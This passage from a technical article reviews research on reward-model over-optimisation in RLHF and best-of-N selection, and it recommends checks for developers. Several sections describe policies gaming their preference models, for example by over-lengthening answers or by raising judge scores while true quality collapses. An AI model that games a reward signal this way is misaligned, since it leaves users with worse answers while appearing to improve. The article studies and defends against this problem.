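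Random scoring errors alone would not cause this decline. If they are normally distributed, with the same variance as true quality, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality, however far the optimisation goes. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers for which the preference model's rules no longer hold. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a point in the training data, but the policy keeps lengthening them beyond that point.

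#### The effect of a small training set

Training preference models on more comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but making four passes through the same data did not.

This threshold doesn't seem to apply to current starting models. Kaufmann and colleagues reached about 71% accuracy with only 580 comparisons, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters. But good accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show that a preference model will stay accurate when answers are optimised against it.

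Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with comparisons for just 1,000 instructions, again using a larger preference model in place of human judges. Training a policy against the resulting preference model improved the policy's answers at first, but beyond a KL divergence of about 200 their grades fell sharply, to below zero. The preference models had only 70 or 160 million parameters, so the drop would probably come later with an 8B model.

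#### How many answers are too many

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains why best-of-N can first help and then hurt on questions with a definite answer. Suppose both groups of scores are normally distributed, correct answers score $g$ points higher on average, and the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is larger by $s$. As the number of answers grows, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually catches up with the highest-scoring correct one, at roughly

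$$N^\star = e^{g^2 / 2s^2}.$$

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.4, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 72% of the time, and $N^\star$ is about 23. If their standard deviation is 1.25, a correct answer wins 73% of the time, and $N^\star$ is about 3,000. It would take thousands of comparisons to tell these two preference models apart by accuracy alone, yet one becomes unreliable with a few dozen answers and the other only with thousands. The formula is an approximation, so it gives the scale of the best $N$, not its exact value.

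### Why an accurate model can be a poor teacher

Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. When all the policy's answers get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that as the variance of the scores shrinks, the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice there.

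To test the theory, the researchers trained five preference models on different mixes of answers. The share of prompts answered by the policy itself, the small Pythia 2.8B, ranged from none to all, and the other answers came from UltraFeedback. A sixth model ranked all answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores. An existing preference model supplied the labels and the final grades, and the researchers put all scores on the same overall scale.

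| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers, % | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, similar scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are largely due to the artificial sixth model, and six models are a small sample for any correlation. Among the other five, variance and accuracy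 on the policy's own answers rise together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

The last column is the more useful warning for developers, because a test on UltraFeedback answers would have favoured the model trained on none of the policy's answers, which was the worst of the five at judging that policy. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Mixing the two sources looks like a good compromise, since the 75% model lost almost no accuracy on the policy's answers and gained ten points on the others.

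High variance in a preference model's scores isn't enough to ensure better answers either. In a second experiment with four public preference models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the most widely varying scores for every policy. Training the policies with this model raised the scores it gave the most, but the true quality of their answers did not rise accordingly. The best of the four models depended on the policy.

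#### Errors that help and errors that hurt

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some scoring errors speed up training. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy initially gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. With correct scores, the policy first settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the preference model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Errors in scoring answers that the policy almost never gives make hardly any difference.

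One study corrected the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking does not count as an error if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average, because training will not make those answers more likely. In tests with four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained against 13 preference models, the corrected measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did. However, its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

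#### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative judges can differ in the same way. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with an ordinary Qwen3 14B. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. But when each judge was used to train Qwen3 8B, the policy kept improving with Qwen3 14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, although the judge's scores for it rose in both cases.

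Lai and colleagues then checked the explanations behind the correct verdicts. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge rightly prefers the kinder answer, but its explanation is that the answer uses bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3 14B. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write bullet points. This effect is plausible, but one pair of judges can't establish it, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them.

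*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for models that score each step of a mathematical solution. A model trained without labels chose among eight solutions about as well as several supervised models did. In reinforcement learning, policies exploited it less often and less severely than they exploited a supervised model trained on the same solutions. A policy's improvement can also be weak evidence of the preference model's quality, since an untrained preference model produced most of Fan and colleagues' gains in mathematics.

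### Testing on the policy's own answers

A developer can catch many of these problems before reinforcement learning begins, starting with a held-out set of the policy's own answers. The policy generates two answers to each of several hundred prompts from the intended use, and the same experts who labelled the training data choose between them. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy of 70% is uncertain by about four points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a preference model that has learned to judge only other models' answers. If the policy generates several more answers to some prompts, the developer can also compare how widely each candidate preference model spreads its scores.

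*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) supports choosing a benchmark that matches the preference model's intended use. Its comparisons reflect individual users' preferences, and scores on them predicted best-of-N and PPO results for personalised answers better than scores on other benchmarks did.

The next step is to test best-of-$N$ selection as $N$ grows. The policy generates 64 answers per prompt, the preference model picks the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and people compare each pick with a random answer. If the picks stop improving or get worse, the preference model is overrating some kind of bad answer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related check that uses labelled outcomes to see whether the highest-scoring answers are the best and sets $N$ accordingly.

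Passing this test is encouraging, but a preference model that passes can still fail in reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 3.2, while Wolf and colleagues' policies went past 200. These figures aren't strictly comparable because reinforcement learning uses more divergence for the same gain, but reinforcement learning also searches much further from the original policy. The Llama-based models in Malik and colleagues' experiment did very well in best-of-16 but failed in PPO. A developer should therefore start with a short training run, save the policy often, and have people compare the saved versions. In Gao and colleagues' tests, penalizing divergence did no better than stopping early.

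### Refreshing the preference model

As the policy changes, the developer can collect comparisons of its newer answers and retrain the preference model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

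Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, each with new comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The collapse from the first round disappeared, and most of the improvement came within three rounds, although some over-optimisation remained. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so part of the benefit came from fresher answers rather than more data.

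Starting each round of policy training from the original policy was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had learned to exploit one preference model often failed to recover when trained against the next one. Averaging the old and new preference models, or their scores, was not clearly better than using the newest model alone.

A cheaper version reuses old labels. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) selected 2,000 existing comparisons whose answers resembled the policy's current ones, and repeated the selection after a round of training. After two rounds, the policies from the four selection methods they tried won 53% to 59% of contests against a policy whose preference model had trained on 2,000 unselected comparisons. Against a policy whose preference model had trained on all 75,000 comparisons, two of the four won 55% and the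 other two won 41%. This is only weak support for the method, because the policy was GPT-2 Medium, a very small 2019 model, and another language model judged the contests.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates an already trained Skywork preference model during reinforcement learning without new labels, using the policy's answers and the preference model's own scores. This costs less than asking people for more labels, but it adds no human judgement, so mistakes that the preference model makes with confidence could remain after the update.
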